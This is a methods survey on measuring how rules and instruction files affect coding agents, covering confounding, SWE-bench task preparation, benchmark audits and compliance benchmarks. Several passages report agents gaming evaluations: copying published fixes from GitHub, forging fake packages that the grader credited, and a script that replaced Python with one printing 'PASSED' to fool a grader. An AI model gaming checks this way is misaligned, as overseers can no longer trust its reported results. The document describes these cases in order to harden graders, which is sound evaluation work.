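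Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, counted the cases where agents followed instructions as well as those where they didn't. They collected instruction files from 268 repositories and linked each version of a file to the commits that agents made while it was in force, 6,541 commits in all. A language model extracted the instructions and wrote a script to check each one that would leave a trace in the changed files. The study left out instructions such as "run the linter" because the files don't show whether the agent did it. The final set contained 2,053 of the 14,902 candidate instructions, each with a script and at least one relevant commit.

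On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits it applied to, but few instructions were close to that average. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. Some of this split arises because 26.3% of the instructions had only one relevant commit, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. But the split remained among instructions with at least five relevant commits.

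A bigger worry is that some scripts did not test what the instruction required. Voria and colleagues checked 94 scripts by hand, and only 67 did. The most common mistake was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular file name, as a requirement, so an agent could obey the rule and still fail the check. Many other scripts reported success when they found nothing to test. The first error lowers the measured compliance rate and the second raises it, and the researchers could not work out the net effect.

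Even a perfect compliance rate would not show that the instructions changed what the agents did. An agent told to "use lowercase names with underscores for Python functions" would probably do so anyway, because that is the usual convention. Voria and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed what the agents would have done without each instruction. They also did not measure whether obeying an instruction made a task harder to finish.

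### Why the records cannot give the effect of a constraint

Even with hundreds of thousands of sessions available, the difference in success rate between sessions with a rule and those without may not reflect the rule's effect. Developers choose when to impose a rule, and whatever leads them to choose it may also affect how well the agent does. This problem is called confounding.

Suppose a rule requiring a new test with every change has no effect on success. Agents solve 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones either way. Careful teams apply the rule to 90% of their tasks, and they trust agents with demanding work, so 80% of their tasks are hard. Casual teams apply the rule to 10% of their tasks, and 20% of their tasks are hard. Each group assigns 1,000 tasks.

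| Tasks | Solved with the rule | Solved without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Careful teams, hard | 288 of 720 (40%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| Careful teams, easy | 144 of 180 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Casual teams, hard | 8 of 20 (40%) | 72 of 180 (40%) |
| Casual teams, easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 576 of 720 (80%) |
| All tasks | 504 of 1,000 (50.4%) | 696 of 1,000 (69.6%) |

The rule seems to lower performance by 19.2 points in the total row, although it makes no difference in any row above it. The whole gap arises because most tasks with the rule come from careful teams and are hard. Collecting more tasks in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

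Real repositories differ enough that a comparison of those with a rule and those without would pick up other differences along with any effect of the rule. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, examined how long agents' pull requests in AIDev waited before someone merged or closed them. About two-fifths of the variation was between repositories, even after accounting for the agent, the size and type of the change, and repository features such as language and popularity. Rejections also varied between repositories. Russo tried to test whether repositories' stated policies on agents explained some of the variation, but too few repositories had such a policy.

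Gaps in real data can be hard to interpret. In Sohail and colleagues' results, maintainers merged 78% of the Copilot pull requests in which someone had asked the agent for further work, and 62% of the others. The feedback may have improved the code, but the gap could also arise because people give feedback mainly on changes they already hope to merge.

Merging is also a doubtful measure of success. Russo found that, of the agent pull requests merged in AIDev's smaller, more detailed dataset, 57.7% were merged within six minutes of opening. If careful teams review changes properly and casual teams merge almost everything, a rule that careful teams favour will appear to lower the merge rate, even if it improves the code.

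### What better comparisons can and cannot fix

One improvement is to compare similar tasks. In the invented example, comparing hard tasks with hard tasks and easy with easy would remove the false loss completely, but only because difficulty alone affects success. Suppose instead that the rule really lowers the success rate by 10 points, and that careful teams also write clearer task descriptions, which raise it by 10. Among hard tasks, agents would then solve 39.7% with the rule and 43.1% without it. The matched comparison would show a loss of about 3 points instead of the true 10, because the better descriptions offset most of the loss.

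Researchers can match tasks only on what the records contain, and should use only what was known before the agent started, such as the text of the bug report. They should not match on the size of the diff, because the rule may change it. If a rule requiring tests makes diffs longer, matching on length would pair small tasks that had the rule with larger tasks that did not.

Matching also discards a lot of data. *VeeReview* (2026) tried to pair agents' pull requests with human ones from the same repository, but 2,194 of 3,760 had no suitable match. Rules in an instruction file would be even harder to study this way. They usually apply to every task in the repository, so there may be no rule-free tasks from the same time for comparison.

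Statistical adjustment can use more of the data, but its results depend on what the researcher adjusts for. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026) found that agents in SWE-chat were only 1.05 times as likely as usual to edit code within three actions of consulting documentation. After adjustment for the stage and length of the session and the type of agent, the odds were 1.33 times as high (95% interval 1.09 to 1.62). The adjusted figure is probably better, but adjusting for task difficulty, which the logs don't record, could change it again.

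Another approach is to follow the same repositories before and after they add a rule, which is feasible with Voria and colleagues' method of linking commits to versions of the instruction file. Comparing each repository with itself removes the effect of any difference between teams that stays the same over time. Other things, such as the model, may change in the same period, and a comparison group of similar repositories that did not add the rule helps account for those changes. If success falls from 70% to 64% in repositories that added the rule and from 71% to 68% in the comparison group over the same months, the estimated effect of the rule is a loss of 3 percentage points. This estimate assumes that without the rule both groups would have changed by the same amount.

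That assumption is weakest when a team adds a rule because something has just gone wrong. Suppose an agent normally succeeds on 70% of a team's tasks but has an unlucky month at 55%, and the team responds with a new rule. The next month the rate returns to 70%, so the rule appears to have added 15 points even if it had no effect. Leaving out the month before the change reduces this error if that month was only unlucky. It doesn't help if the team had started a harder project, because the harder tasks and the rule would then start at about the same time. Tang, Chen and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to explain why failures differed between code editors and the command line, and concluded that fully separating the causes would require controlled deployments.

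## Choosing and preparing tasks from repository history

A controlled comparison needs tasks that an agent can attempt many times from the same starting point, and a grader that applies the same criteria to every attempt. Live projects rarely offer this, so researchers usually take a bug that developers have fixed, restore the code to its state before the fix, and ask the agent to repair the bug. The project's tests can then grade the result.

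### How SWE-bench turns an issue into a task

*SWE-bench* (2023) made this method standard. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python repositories. Each task pairs a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) with the pull request that resolved it. The best model at the time, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

The invented CSV bug, in which an export drops the last row of a table with exactly 1,000 rows, illustrates the method. The benchmark's builders find the merged pull request that fixed the bug and check out the commit just before it, which still has the bug. The agent receives this copy of the code and the text of the issue. The pull request's change to the export function becomes the reference patch, and its changes to the test files become hidden tests.

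They then run the tests with and without the reference patch. Some tests, such as one that exports 1,000 rows and counts them, fail without the patch and pass with it. These fail-to-pass tests show whether the agent fixed the bug. Other tests, such as one that exports ten rows, pass both times. These pass-to-pass tests show whether the agent broke something that used to work. A run solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

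The weakness of this method is that developers write tests to check their own fix, so the tests can reject other fixes that would work. Issues can also be too vague to act on without the original discussion. To remove the worst cases, OpenAI had three developers review each of 1,699 tasks. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 93 professional developers took part. They kept 500 tasks, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. For more than a year, AI companies reported scores on this set for nearly every major model.

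### What later audits found

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a February 2026 audit of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. That rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500, although some of the other 362 may also be flawed.

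In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one issue is a request for pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of Python code, to use type hints. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original developer created but that does not appear in the issue. An agent can make pyreverse use type hints correctly and still fail, because the test file crashes if it can't find a function with that name.

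In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the task description left out. For example, a pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three separate issues in one function, but the task described only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI also found contamination, meaning that models had seen the tasks or their solutions in training. It had GPT-5 question three other models about each task over 15 turns. GPT-5.2 produced the exact reference patch for one task after seeing a short snippet of the issue, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another from the task's ID alone. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change along with the file name and the developer's comment, word for word. GPT-5 had the answers while questioning the models, so OpenAI used another model to check that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

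Memory of this kind can help an agent pass an unfair test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task in Django, a web framework, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around the version used in the task. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks with larger changes and more detailed instructions.

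OpenAI retracted that recommendation about five months later, after its audit found many broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which OpenAI published in July 2026, notes that the best scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In the audit, AI agents under human supervision counted 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and experienced engineers counted 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass, which is the opposite of pyreverse's flaw.

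Later research found that overly strict tests are common. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models compare each task's description with its tests, and both models flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of SWE-Bench Pro as too strict. On Verified, the 30 best submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. When Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests on flagged tasks, 61% of 2,186 failed patches passed. Some of those patches may still have been wrong, because loosening any test lets some incorrect patches through. When the tests were loosened on tasks that neither model had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed.

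*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) has more direct evidence from an audit of SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training agents. For each suspicious test, a coding agent wrote a different fix that followed the task description, then ran the tests to see whether they rejected it. The audit concluded that 1,091 of 2,265 tasks had tests that reject valid fixes, and two families of models agreed on 963 of these.

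*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough repair so far. It repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, leaving 642. Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness solves all but four of these (99.4%). Faults in the benchmark therefore accounted for a large part of what had looked like the limits of coding agents.

### Which flaws cancel between the arms

Bad tasks distort a constraint study less than a leaderboard, because the study compares the same agent with and without the added constraint. If an agent never guesses the name `get_annotation`, it fails the pyreverse task in both arms, and the task adds nothing to the difference between them.

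Tasks whose tests no reasonable fix can pass shrink the measured effect of a constraint. Suppose that a set of 100 tasks includes 20 of these. On the other 80, the agent solves 60 without the constraint and 52 with it, a loss of 10 percentage points. Over the full set, the rates are 60% and 52%, a loss of only 8 points. If the non-inferiority margin is 9 points, then ignoring chance variation, the constraint passes on the full set but fails on the valid tasks. The error always makes the constraint look less harmful, so it weakens a team's claim that the constraint does little harm.

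Contamination can also hide the effect of a constraint on searching the code or running experiments. An agent that has memorized a fix has little need to do either, so it may produce the fix in both arms. The same constraint might reduce performance much more on private code that was not in the model's training data.

Other flaws affect one arm more than the other, depending on the constraint:

| Flaw in the task or grader | Constraint under study | Likely distortion |
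|---|---|---|
| The agent can download the published fix | No network access | The unconstrained arm copies answers, so the constraint looks too costly |
| The grader trusts the container the agent worked in | No network access | The constrained arm gets credit for faked packages, so the constraint looks too cheap |
| The grader can't install hidden tests over files the agent edited | No edits to test files | Only the unconstrained arm loses correct work, so the constraint looks helpful |
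| Tests accept incomplete fixes | A limit on the size of the diff | Small, incomplete fixes pass, so the constraint looks too cheap |
| Tests require an unstated name or design | A limit on new functions or files | The constraint changes how often the agent matches the original design, in either direction |

The first of these can be very large. With the network open, one frontier model copied reference solutions verbatim from GitHub on 351 of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are nearly 16% of the benchmark. A study of network access on these tasks could have reported a large loss, much of it because the agent could no longer look up the answer. To avoid this, a team can block the sites that host the solution in both arms and vary only the rest of the network.

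Dan and colleagues also documented the problems in the next two rows of the table. With the network closed, some agents that couldn't download a package made a fake one outside their diff, and the old grader gave them credit for it. In 44 other runs, the grader couldn't apply its hidden tests because the agent had edited the same supporting files, so it marked the work as failed.

A team that finds a flawed task can rewrite the description, loosen the tests or drop the task. Dan and colleagues rewrote the description if it was at fault and generally dropped the task if the tests were at fault. They never changed a hidden test to match a description. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, then had to solve each rewritten task from the new text. This is a strong check, but rewriting is hard because a description that states everything the tests require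 can easily give away the solution. In the SWE-Gym audit, only 184 of 588 attempted repairs, nearly all of them additions to the description, passed a leak check and a second audit. For *WideSWE*, a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) loosened or removed tests in 88 of the 120 tasks. Two reviewers had to agree that each revision kept the behaviour the task asked for.

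For a constraint study, dropping a doubtful task usually takes less work than repairing it. The team must decide which tasks to drop or repair before it sees any results from the constrained arm. If it inspects only the tasks that failed under the constraint and drops those with questionable tests, it will remove some real failures while keeping successes whose tests are just as questionable.

### Mining new tasks from merged pull requests

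A team can also build tasks from its own repositories. Such tasks resemble the work the team cares about, and if the code is private, a model is much less likely to have been trained on the fixes. A model may have been trained on a public fix unless developers published it after the model's training data ends. Newer models can have later training data, so the team should record when each fix became public.

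In *Skill Issue*, Kozyrev, Kozyrev and Podkopaev (2026) mined three Kotlin projects to test whether written guidance helps an agent. They obtained 119 usable tasks from 660 merged pull requests in koog, a framework for building AI agents, and 131 from 452 in a second project, ktor. They lost candidates at every stage, so relaxing one rule would not have helped much. Some old changes no longer fitted the current code, some had no tests that could detect them, and sometimes the reference patch failed.

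Other repositories yield very few tasks. In tracy, a package had been renamed, so hardly any old changes still matched the code, and 203 pull requests produced only five tasks. Changes that span repositories also take a lot of work to prepare. Wang and colleagues had 635 promising candidates after manual review but could get only 240 to run, and 192 of those had suitable tests.

A team can recreate the original problem in two ways. SWE-bench goes back to the commit before each fix, which makes most changes usable but places every task in a different version of the project. Kozyrev and colleagues first tried this, then switched to undoing each change in one recent version. Their reason applies equally to constraints, because a rule such as "edit only files in the export directory" makes no sense in an old version where that directory doesn't exist. With a single version, the team can write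 one rule and apply it to every task.

Undoing a change in newer code is difficult. The change reversed cleanly in only 25 of koog's 119 tasks, and a language model had to reconstruct the old code for many of the others. The model sometimes removed the line that called a fix but left the fix in the file, so the agent only had to restore the call. It also removed imports that other code still needed, which stopped the project from compiling. An automatic check for these two errors rejected 56 of 280 candidate tasks in koog, and 36 of those had already passed validation, which runs the tests.

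Many pull requests have no linked issue to use as the task description, and their own descriptions often explain the solution because developers write them after finishing the work. Kozyrev and colleagues had a model rewrite such descriptions as ordinary bug reports, then compared each report with the reference patch to check that it didn't reveal the answer.

Running the agent cost an average of $0.84 per attempt with Sonnet 4.6. Three runs of 119 tasks in both arms would therefore cost about $600, so a team may run out of tasks before it runs out of money. A team that needs several hundred tasks will probably have to combine repositories. Mining also selects for changes that tests can detect, so results from these tasks may not apply to documentation, configuration or visual design.

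### Choosing a useful range of difficulty

A task that an agent solves in every run of both arms, or in none, adds zero to the difference in success rates. Such tasks can make up most of a benchmark. In *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) gave two agents 100 SWE-bench tasks with three different sets of tools and ran each combination three times. Claude Code had the same outcome in all nine runs on 74% of the tasks, and Codex on 79%. Only the remaining quarter or so of the tasks provided information about how the tools affected success.

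Before a study begins, the team knows only how the agent performs without the constraint. If the agent always solves a task without the constraint, it may still fail when the constraint applies. If it never solves the task, the result can change only if the constraint helps, which is less likely. High scores are therefore a smaller problem here than in studies of something meant to help. Kozyrev and colleagues describe earlier work on written guidance in which the agent already solved 100% of one repository's tasks, so guidance could not raise the score, although a constraint could have lowered it.

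Very easy tasks are still a poor choice if the agent can solve them in many ways, because if a constraint blocks one way, the agent can use another. Tasks the agent solves in only some runs are the most sensitive, because a small constraint can decide the result. A good set has many of these, along with harder tasks that the agent usually solves.

Tasks that are informative for one agent may be useless for another. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex nine times each on the same 15 tasks. Six tasks had mixed results for exactly one agent. Claude Code succeeded four times on one of these tasks and Codex never did, while on another Claude Code succeeded every time and Codex six times. The agents broadly agreed about which tasks were hard (a correlation of 0.75), but a set chosen to suit Codex would still have included many tasks that were uninformative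 for Claude Code.

The team should therefore screen tasks with the exact model and harness it plans to study, and screen again if either changes. This can take many runs. Khatri screened 84 candidates with Codex and added only four tasks with mixed results.

A team that selects tasks with a screening run needs fresh runs for both the constrained and unconstrained arms of its study. Suppose an agent has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and the team keeps the 50 or so that the agent solves in a single screening run. The success rate on those tasks is 100% in the screening run but will be about 50% in the next one. If the team uses the screening run as its unconstrained arm, a constraint with no effect will appear to lower the success rate by about 50 percentage points.

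Choosing sensitive tasks also makes the average loss larger than it would be in ordinary work. If the constraint lowers scores by 15 points on tasks with mixed results and has no effect on other tasks, and the mixed-result tasks make up 30% of a team's normal work, the overall loss is 4.5 points. The team should estimate that share from a random sample of its tasks before applying the result to everyday work.

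### Preparing the tasks and checking them

Small mistakes in preparation can hand the agent the answer or fail correct work. Yang, Yu and Desell describe their procedure in unusual detail, and Dan and colleagues add a separate container for grading. Together they suggest these steps for each run:

1. Start the agent in a fresh container with the code at the chosen commit. Resetting the repository after the previous run is not enough, because files that the agent created can survive.
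2. Reduce the project's history to a single commit and delete all other branches, tags and logs. Otherwise the agent may be able to read the fix with one git command.
3. Keep the hidden tests out of the container until the agent has stopped.
4. Save the agent's diff and apply it to a second fresh container.
5. Restore every test file that the hidden tests will replace, and delete any new file whose name clashes with one of them. Then add the hidden tests.
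6. Confirm that the test program can find the hidden tests, then run them. Yang, Yu and Desell count a run as failed if it finds none, so that an empty test run can't pass as a success.

The second container matters because an agent can change much more than the project's code. Dan and colleagues wrote a script that edited no source files and replaced the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The original SWE-Bench Pro grader, which ran in the agent's own container, marked the task as solved. A fresh container doesn't protect against a fake package inside the diff, so Dan and colleagues also search the diffs for signs of forgery.

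Step 5 discards some of the agent's work, which complicates compliance checks if the constraint is "add a test with every fix". The team should check compliance on the saved diff, before the grader overwrites anything.

Before the first agent runs, the team should use steps 4 to 6 to check that the reference patch passes and that an empty patch, which changes nothing, fails. If the reference patch fails, the environment or the tests are broken. If the empty patch passes, the tests can't detect the problem. All 642 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 meet both conditions.

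Repeating these checks several times on the study's machines is worthwhile because some tests pass only intermittently or depend on the local setup. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports results for only the 484 of 500 tasks that validate on Epoch AI's infrastructure.

Testing the reference patch and the empty patch can't reveal every flaw in a task. The pyreverse task passes both checks because the reference patch creates `get_annotation` and the empty patch doesn't. Finding that problem takes a second correct solution, written by someone who hasn't seen the first. If the team can't do this for every task, it can start with the tasks that the agent repeatedly fails without the constraint, and read the failed tests to see whether they require something missing from the description. None of these checks show whether a maintainer would accept a passing patch.

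Constraints on the agent should not accidentally apply to the grader. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, 32 tasks download packages while the tests run, so Dan and colleagues block network access while the agent works and restore it for grading. Otherwise, correct fixes could fail because the tests were missing a package. The team also needs to check that each task can still be solved under the constraint, and the reference patch alone may not be enough to show this.

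## Adding a constraint as an instruction

The simplest way to constrain an agent is to state the constraint in the prompt or in an instruction file that the harness loads at the start of each session. This takes a minute to set up, and it can cover rules that software can't enforce, such as "explain why you chose this fix". But the agent may overlook the rule, misread it or stop following it partway through the task.

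### Writing a constraint that a grader can check

Zhu and colleagues set five conditions for the constraints in ANCHOR. A constraint must be something a senior engineer could plausibly ask for, it must refer to details of the task, and it must not describe the reference patch. The agent must also be able to finish the task while obeying the constraint, and a grader must be able to decide objectively whether the agent obeyed it. "Give every new function a comment that explains its purpose" meets these conditions, but "Write clean code" does not, because reasonable graders would disagree about whether the agent had done so.

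For the invented CSV bug, in which an export drops the last of exactly 1,000 rows, a team might write these:

| Constraint | Evidence | The agent obeyed if |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only files in `export/` and `tests/export/` | Diff | Every changed path is in one of those directories |
| Change at most 40 lines outside the tests | Diff | Added plus deleted lines come to 40 or fewer |
| Reproduce the bug before you edit any source file | Log | A command shows 999 exported rows before the first edit |
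| Add a test that catches the bug | Diff and a test run | The new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code |
| Run the export tests after your last edit | Log | The tests start after the last edit and finish |
| List every test command you ran, with its result | Final message and log | The list matches the log, with nothing missing or invented |

A diff records only the net change, so it won't show that an agent edited a forbidden file and then restored it. That doesn't matter to a reviewer who just wants a small change, but a team worried about an agent touching live settings needs the log, even for a rule about files.

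Some rules apply only in certain cases. If the rule is "update the README when you change a public function" and the agent changes no public function, the agent has neither followed nor broken it. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark of instruction following, therefore has a third verdict, "not applicable". Counting such cases as compliance would inflate the compliance rate.

Two of ANCHOR's conditions are that the agent can still finish the task and that the constraint does not describe the reference patch. These are hard to satisfy together when the constraint limits which files the agent may edit. Restricting edits to a directory that excludes the faulty file makes the task impossible, but "edit only `export/rows.py`" reveals where the bug is. Only the constrained arm gets that hint, which raises its success rate and makes the constraint seem less harmful than it is. ANCHOR's instructions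 to the model that wrote its constraints give the example of a reference patch that changes two files, where a limit of five files is reasonable but a limit of exactly two gives away the patch's size. The model had seen the patch, however, so Zhu and colleagues can't rule out subtler hints. A team can reduce this risk by having one person write the constraints without seeing the patch and another check them against it.

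Adding the constraint should not change anything else in the prompt. *XYEval* (2026) tested how agents respond to misleading suggestions in SWE-bench Verified tasks. This required rewriting some of the task descriptions, so it also tested rewritten descriptions that kept the original user's directions, as a control. Rewriting alone lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate only from 77.2% to 76.6%, while rewriting with a misleading suggestion lowered it to 68.8%. Without the control, readers could not tell how much of the 8.4-point loss came from the new wording.

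The constraint should also stay in the same place throughout the study. In *MTAC-IFBench* (2026), which gives agents several requests in a row, compliance declined much less over the session for rules in a repository's policy file than for rules in the user's messages. Agents also found it harder to follow a rule that replaced an earlier one than an entirely new rule.

### How ANCHOR measured compliance

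ANCHOR's 358 tasks come from 23 repositories in eight groups of programming languages. Zhu and colleagues studied what developers ask of agents in practice and sorted the requests into 78 kinds. For each task, a language model chose suitable kinds and wrote about eight specific constraints, for a total of 2,836. Another 600 checks cover relations between constraints, such as doing one thing before another or giving priority to one of two conflicting rules.

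Five senior engineers reviewed the constraints for 50 of the tasks and judged 94% of them feasible. But with eight constraints per task, about two in five tasks would have at least one infeasible constraint if the remaining 6% were distributed randomly.

Nine models attempted the tasks in two harnesses, OpenCode and Cline, and a tenth, Claude Opus 4.8, attempted them in Cline only, making 19 model-harness pairings. Each pairing was given only the task in one condition and the task with added constraints in the other. A task counted as solved if the project's own tests passed.

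Simple programs checked the rules that depended only on paths, counts or commands, and a language model judged the rest. The model received a question, a pass condition and an excerpt from the diff or log, and returned pass or fail with a short reason.

To test this judge, Zhu and colleagues compared its verdicts on 480 checks with the majority verdicts of five engineers who had not helped to build ANCHOR. The judge agreed with the majority on 89.4% of the checks. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. The engineers' agreement with one another was only slightly higher, at 0.83. On the difficult checks of order and priority, the judge's kappa fell to 0.69.

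Three kinds of error account for 87% of the disagreements. The judge tended to pass reports that included only some of the required items, to accept steps in the wrong order as long as both eventually happened, and to credit agents for mentioning a rule they had not followed. In all three, the judge counts violations as compliance, so ANCHOR's compliance rates are probably somewhat too high. The last error also biases the comparison between arms, because only agents that have read a rule are likely to mention it. A judge that rewards mentions will therefore exaggerate how much the instruction improved compliance. A team that tests its own judge should include runs from both arms and hide from the labelers which arm each run came from.

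Compliance varied by type of rule. In the 14 pairings that Zhu and colleagues analysed most closely, agents obeyed 72.4% of rules about dependencies and 66.6% of rules about the scope of changes, but only 56.6% of testing rules, 50.1% of workflow rules and 41.0% of reporting rules. An agent can often obey "do not add a new library" by working as usual, but "reproduce the bug first" requires an extra step at the right moment. When a rule required a particular order, agents completed both steps in that order only 46.7% of the time, and the true figure is probably lower because the judge was lenient about order.

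The best system, Opus 4.8 in Cline, obeyed 70.1% of individual constraints but passed every check on only 19.0% of tasks. Much of this gap arises because a single failed check fails the whole task. An agent that obeyed each of eight constraints 70% of the time, independently of the others, would obey all eight on about 6% of tasks. The actual figure is about three times that, so Opus's failures must cluster in certain tasks.

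### Why a change near zero does not make constraints free

With the eight constraints, completion changed by an average of +0.7 points over the 14 pairings, with a range from −4.1 to +4.5. The other five pairings, including Opus 4.8, all completed fewer tasks with the constraints, and the average over all 19 is +0.1. The +0.7 average therefore depends partly on which pairings it includes, and may not show that agents can work under eight constraints without completing fewer tasks.

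A more serious problem is that agents followed only 58% of single constraints on average across the same 14 pairings. An ignored rule can still distract an agent or take up space in its context, so the average change measures the effect of mentioning the constraints, which could be much smaller than the effect of following them.

Zhu and colleagues also report no repeated runs, so chance could explain most of the individual changes. When Liu and Han reran hard tasks with nothing changed, a median of 13% of outcomes flipped. At that rate, about 47 of ANCHOR's 358 tasks would flip between identical runs. If each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the completion rate would often move by 2 points and occasionally by nearly 4. Twelve of the 14 changes are within that range. This is only a rough guide because the flip rate comes from other tasks and agents, but it shows that changes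 of +4.5 points for one pairing and −4.1 for another need not mean that constraints help the first and harm the second.

ANCHOR also tested constraints in groups, so it can't separate their effects. A rule that requires a regression test might help an agent notice a faulty fix, while a limit on changed lines in the same task might prevent a good one. A team considering only the line limit would learn little from the combined effect.

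The headline results omit the share of tasks that an agent both solved and passed every check on. It can be calculated for 18 pairings, because Zhu and colleagues report how often each passed every check on the tasks it solved. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode solved 36.3% of tasks and passed every check on 13.8% of those, which comes to 5.0% of all tasks, or 18 out of 358. This is the highest figure among the 18 pairings, and the lowest is about 0.3%. For Opus 4.8, the figure can't be higher than 19.0%, the share of tasks on which it passed every check, solved or not. These numbers are very low partly because one failed check, however minor, rules out the whole task.

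### Scoring both arms for compliance

ANCHOR reports compliance only for runs with the constraints, so it can't show how often agents would have done the same things unprompted. In *SWE-Gate*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured compliance in runs with and without the constraints. They took constraints from real code review comments and built 303 tasks around them in 75 Python repositories. In one task, a data library silently accepts a type of data it doesn't support. The agent has to make the library raise an error, and the constraint is that the error message must name the unsupported type.

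Each task has one set of tests for the bug and another for the constraint. It also has two sample fixes. One passes both sets, which proves that an agent can satisfy both requirements. The other fixes the bug but breaks the constraint, so fixing the bug is not enough to satisfy the constraint. For each task, the agent received the same description of the bug whether or not it was also given a description of the constraint, and it never saw the tests.

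| Model | Solved, without → with | Obeyed, among solved | Solved and obeyed, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.6% → 74.9% | 54.6% → 70.5% | 41.3% → 52.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 71.6% → 61.7% | 50.7% → 64.2% | 36.3% → 39.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.0% → 66.7% | 54.2% → 64.4% | 38.0% → 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.8% → 9.2% | 20.8% → 46.4% | 3.3% → 4.3% |

Even when GPT-5.5 was not given the constraint, more than half of its working fixes met it. Adding the instruction raised compliance by only about 16 points, to 70.5%. Scoring only the constrained arm might have made the instruction appear responsible for all of that compliance.

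In the success column, all four models solved fewer tasks when they knew about the constraint, with GPT-5.4-mini solving 30 fewer. This differs from ANCHOR's result, possibly because SWE-Gate includes only constraints that a natural fix can break, so obeying them usually takes extra work on the code. Many of ANCHOR's constraints concern the process or the final report instead. SWE-Gate has only one run per model, task and condition, so GPT-5.5's loss of 0.7 points could easily be chance, though a loss of nearly 10 points is less likely to be.

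The two arms solved different tasks, so comparing them on the middle column requires some caution. If a constraint makes an agent fail the tasks where complying is hardest, those tasks drop out of the column, and compliance appears to rise even if the agent is no more likely to comply on any given task. The last column avoids this problem by counting every task.

A rule may also have no effect because the agent no longer makes the mistake that prompted it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, replayed five past failures from a personal repository with and without the rule or automatic check that had fixed each one. The agent, now running on a newer model, finished four of the tasks. In three of them the old failure never occurred, even without the fix. The study used only one repository and three runs per condition, so the proportion is unreliable, but the procedure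 takes little effort. A team can first run the agent without the proposed rule and count how often it breaks it. If it never does, any change in success after adding the rule must come from chance or from the instruction distracting the agent.

### Instruction files that inform and files that restrict

Much of the experimental evidence on written instructions comes from files such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md, which developers keep in a repository for agents to read. These files contain both facts and instructions, and compliance applies only to the instructions. A fact such as "The tests are in `tests/unit`" might help the agent succeed. An instruction such as "Do not edit generated files" restricts the agent, which might then fail on tasks it could otherwise have solved.

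*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 679 such files and used a language model to sort their 25,532 rules. The model labelled 64.9% as information about the project and only 3.0% as safety rules, such as a ban on changing unrelated files. The other categories included code style, working methods and tools. An experiment that adds or removes a whole file therefore provides little evidence about the effect of restrictions. If the information helps and the restrictions hurt, the two effects could cancel out.

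*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of success with and without these files. It uses 138 new tasks built from 12 repositories whose developers had written a file for agents, and 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. Four agents attempted each task once without a file and once with a model-generated file. The agents also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own file.

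Neither kind of file changed the success rate significantly. The developers' files raised it by an average of 2.4 points, but with a p-value of 0.21, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a small loss to a gain of about 6 points. The generated files lowered it by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite and 2 points on the new tasks. The increase in cost was much clearer. Generated files raised the cost of a run by 20% to 23% on average, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

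The logs help explain the extra cost. With a file present, agents ran more tests, searched and read more files, and used more of the project's own tools. They used the package manager uv an average of 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents generally follow the instructions, so poor compliance does not explain the lack of improvement. This evidence is weaker than checking compliance with each rule, because projects that mention uv are also the ones that use it. Codebase overviews, which agent developers recommend, did not help agents find the relevant files sooner.

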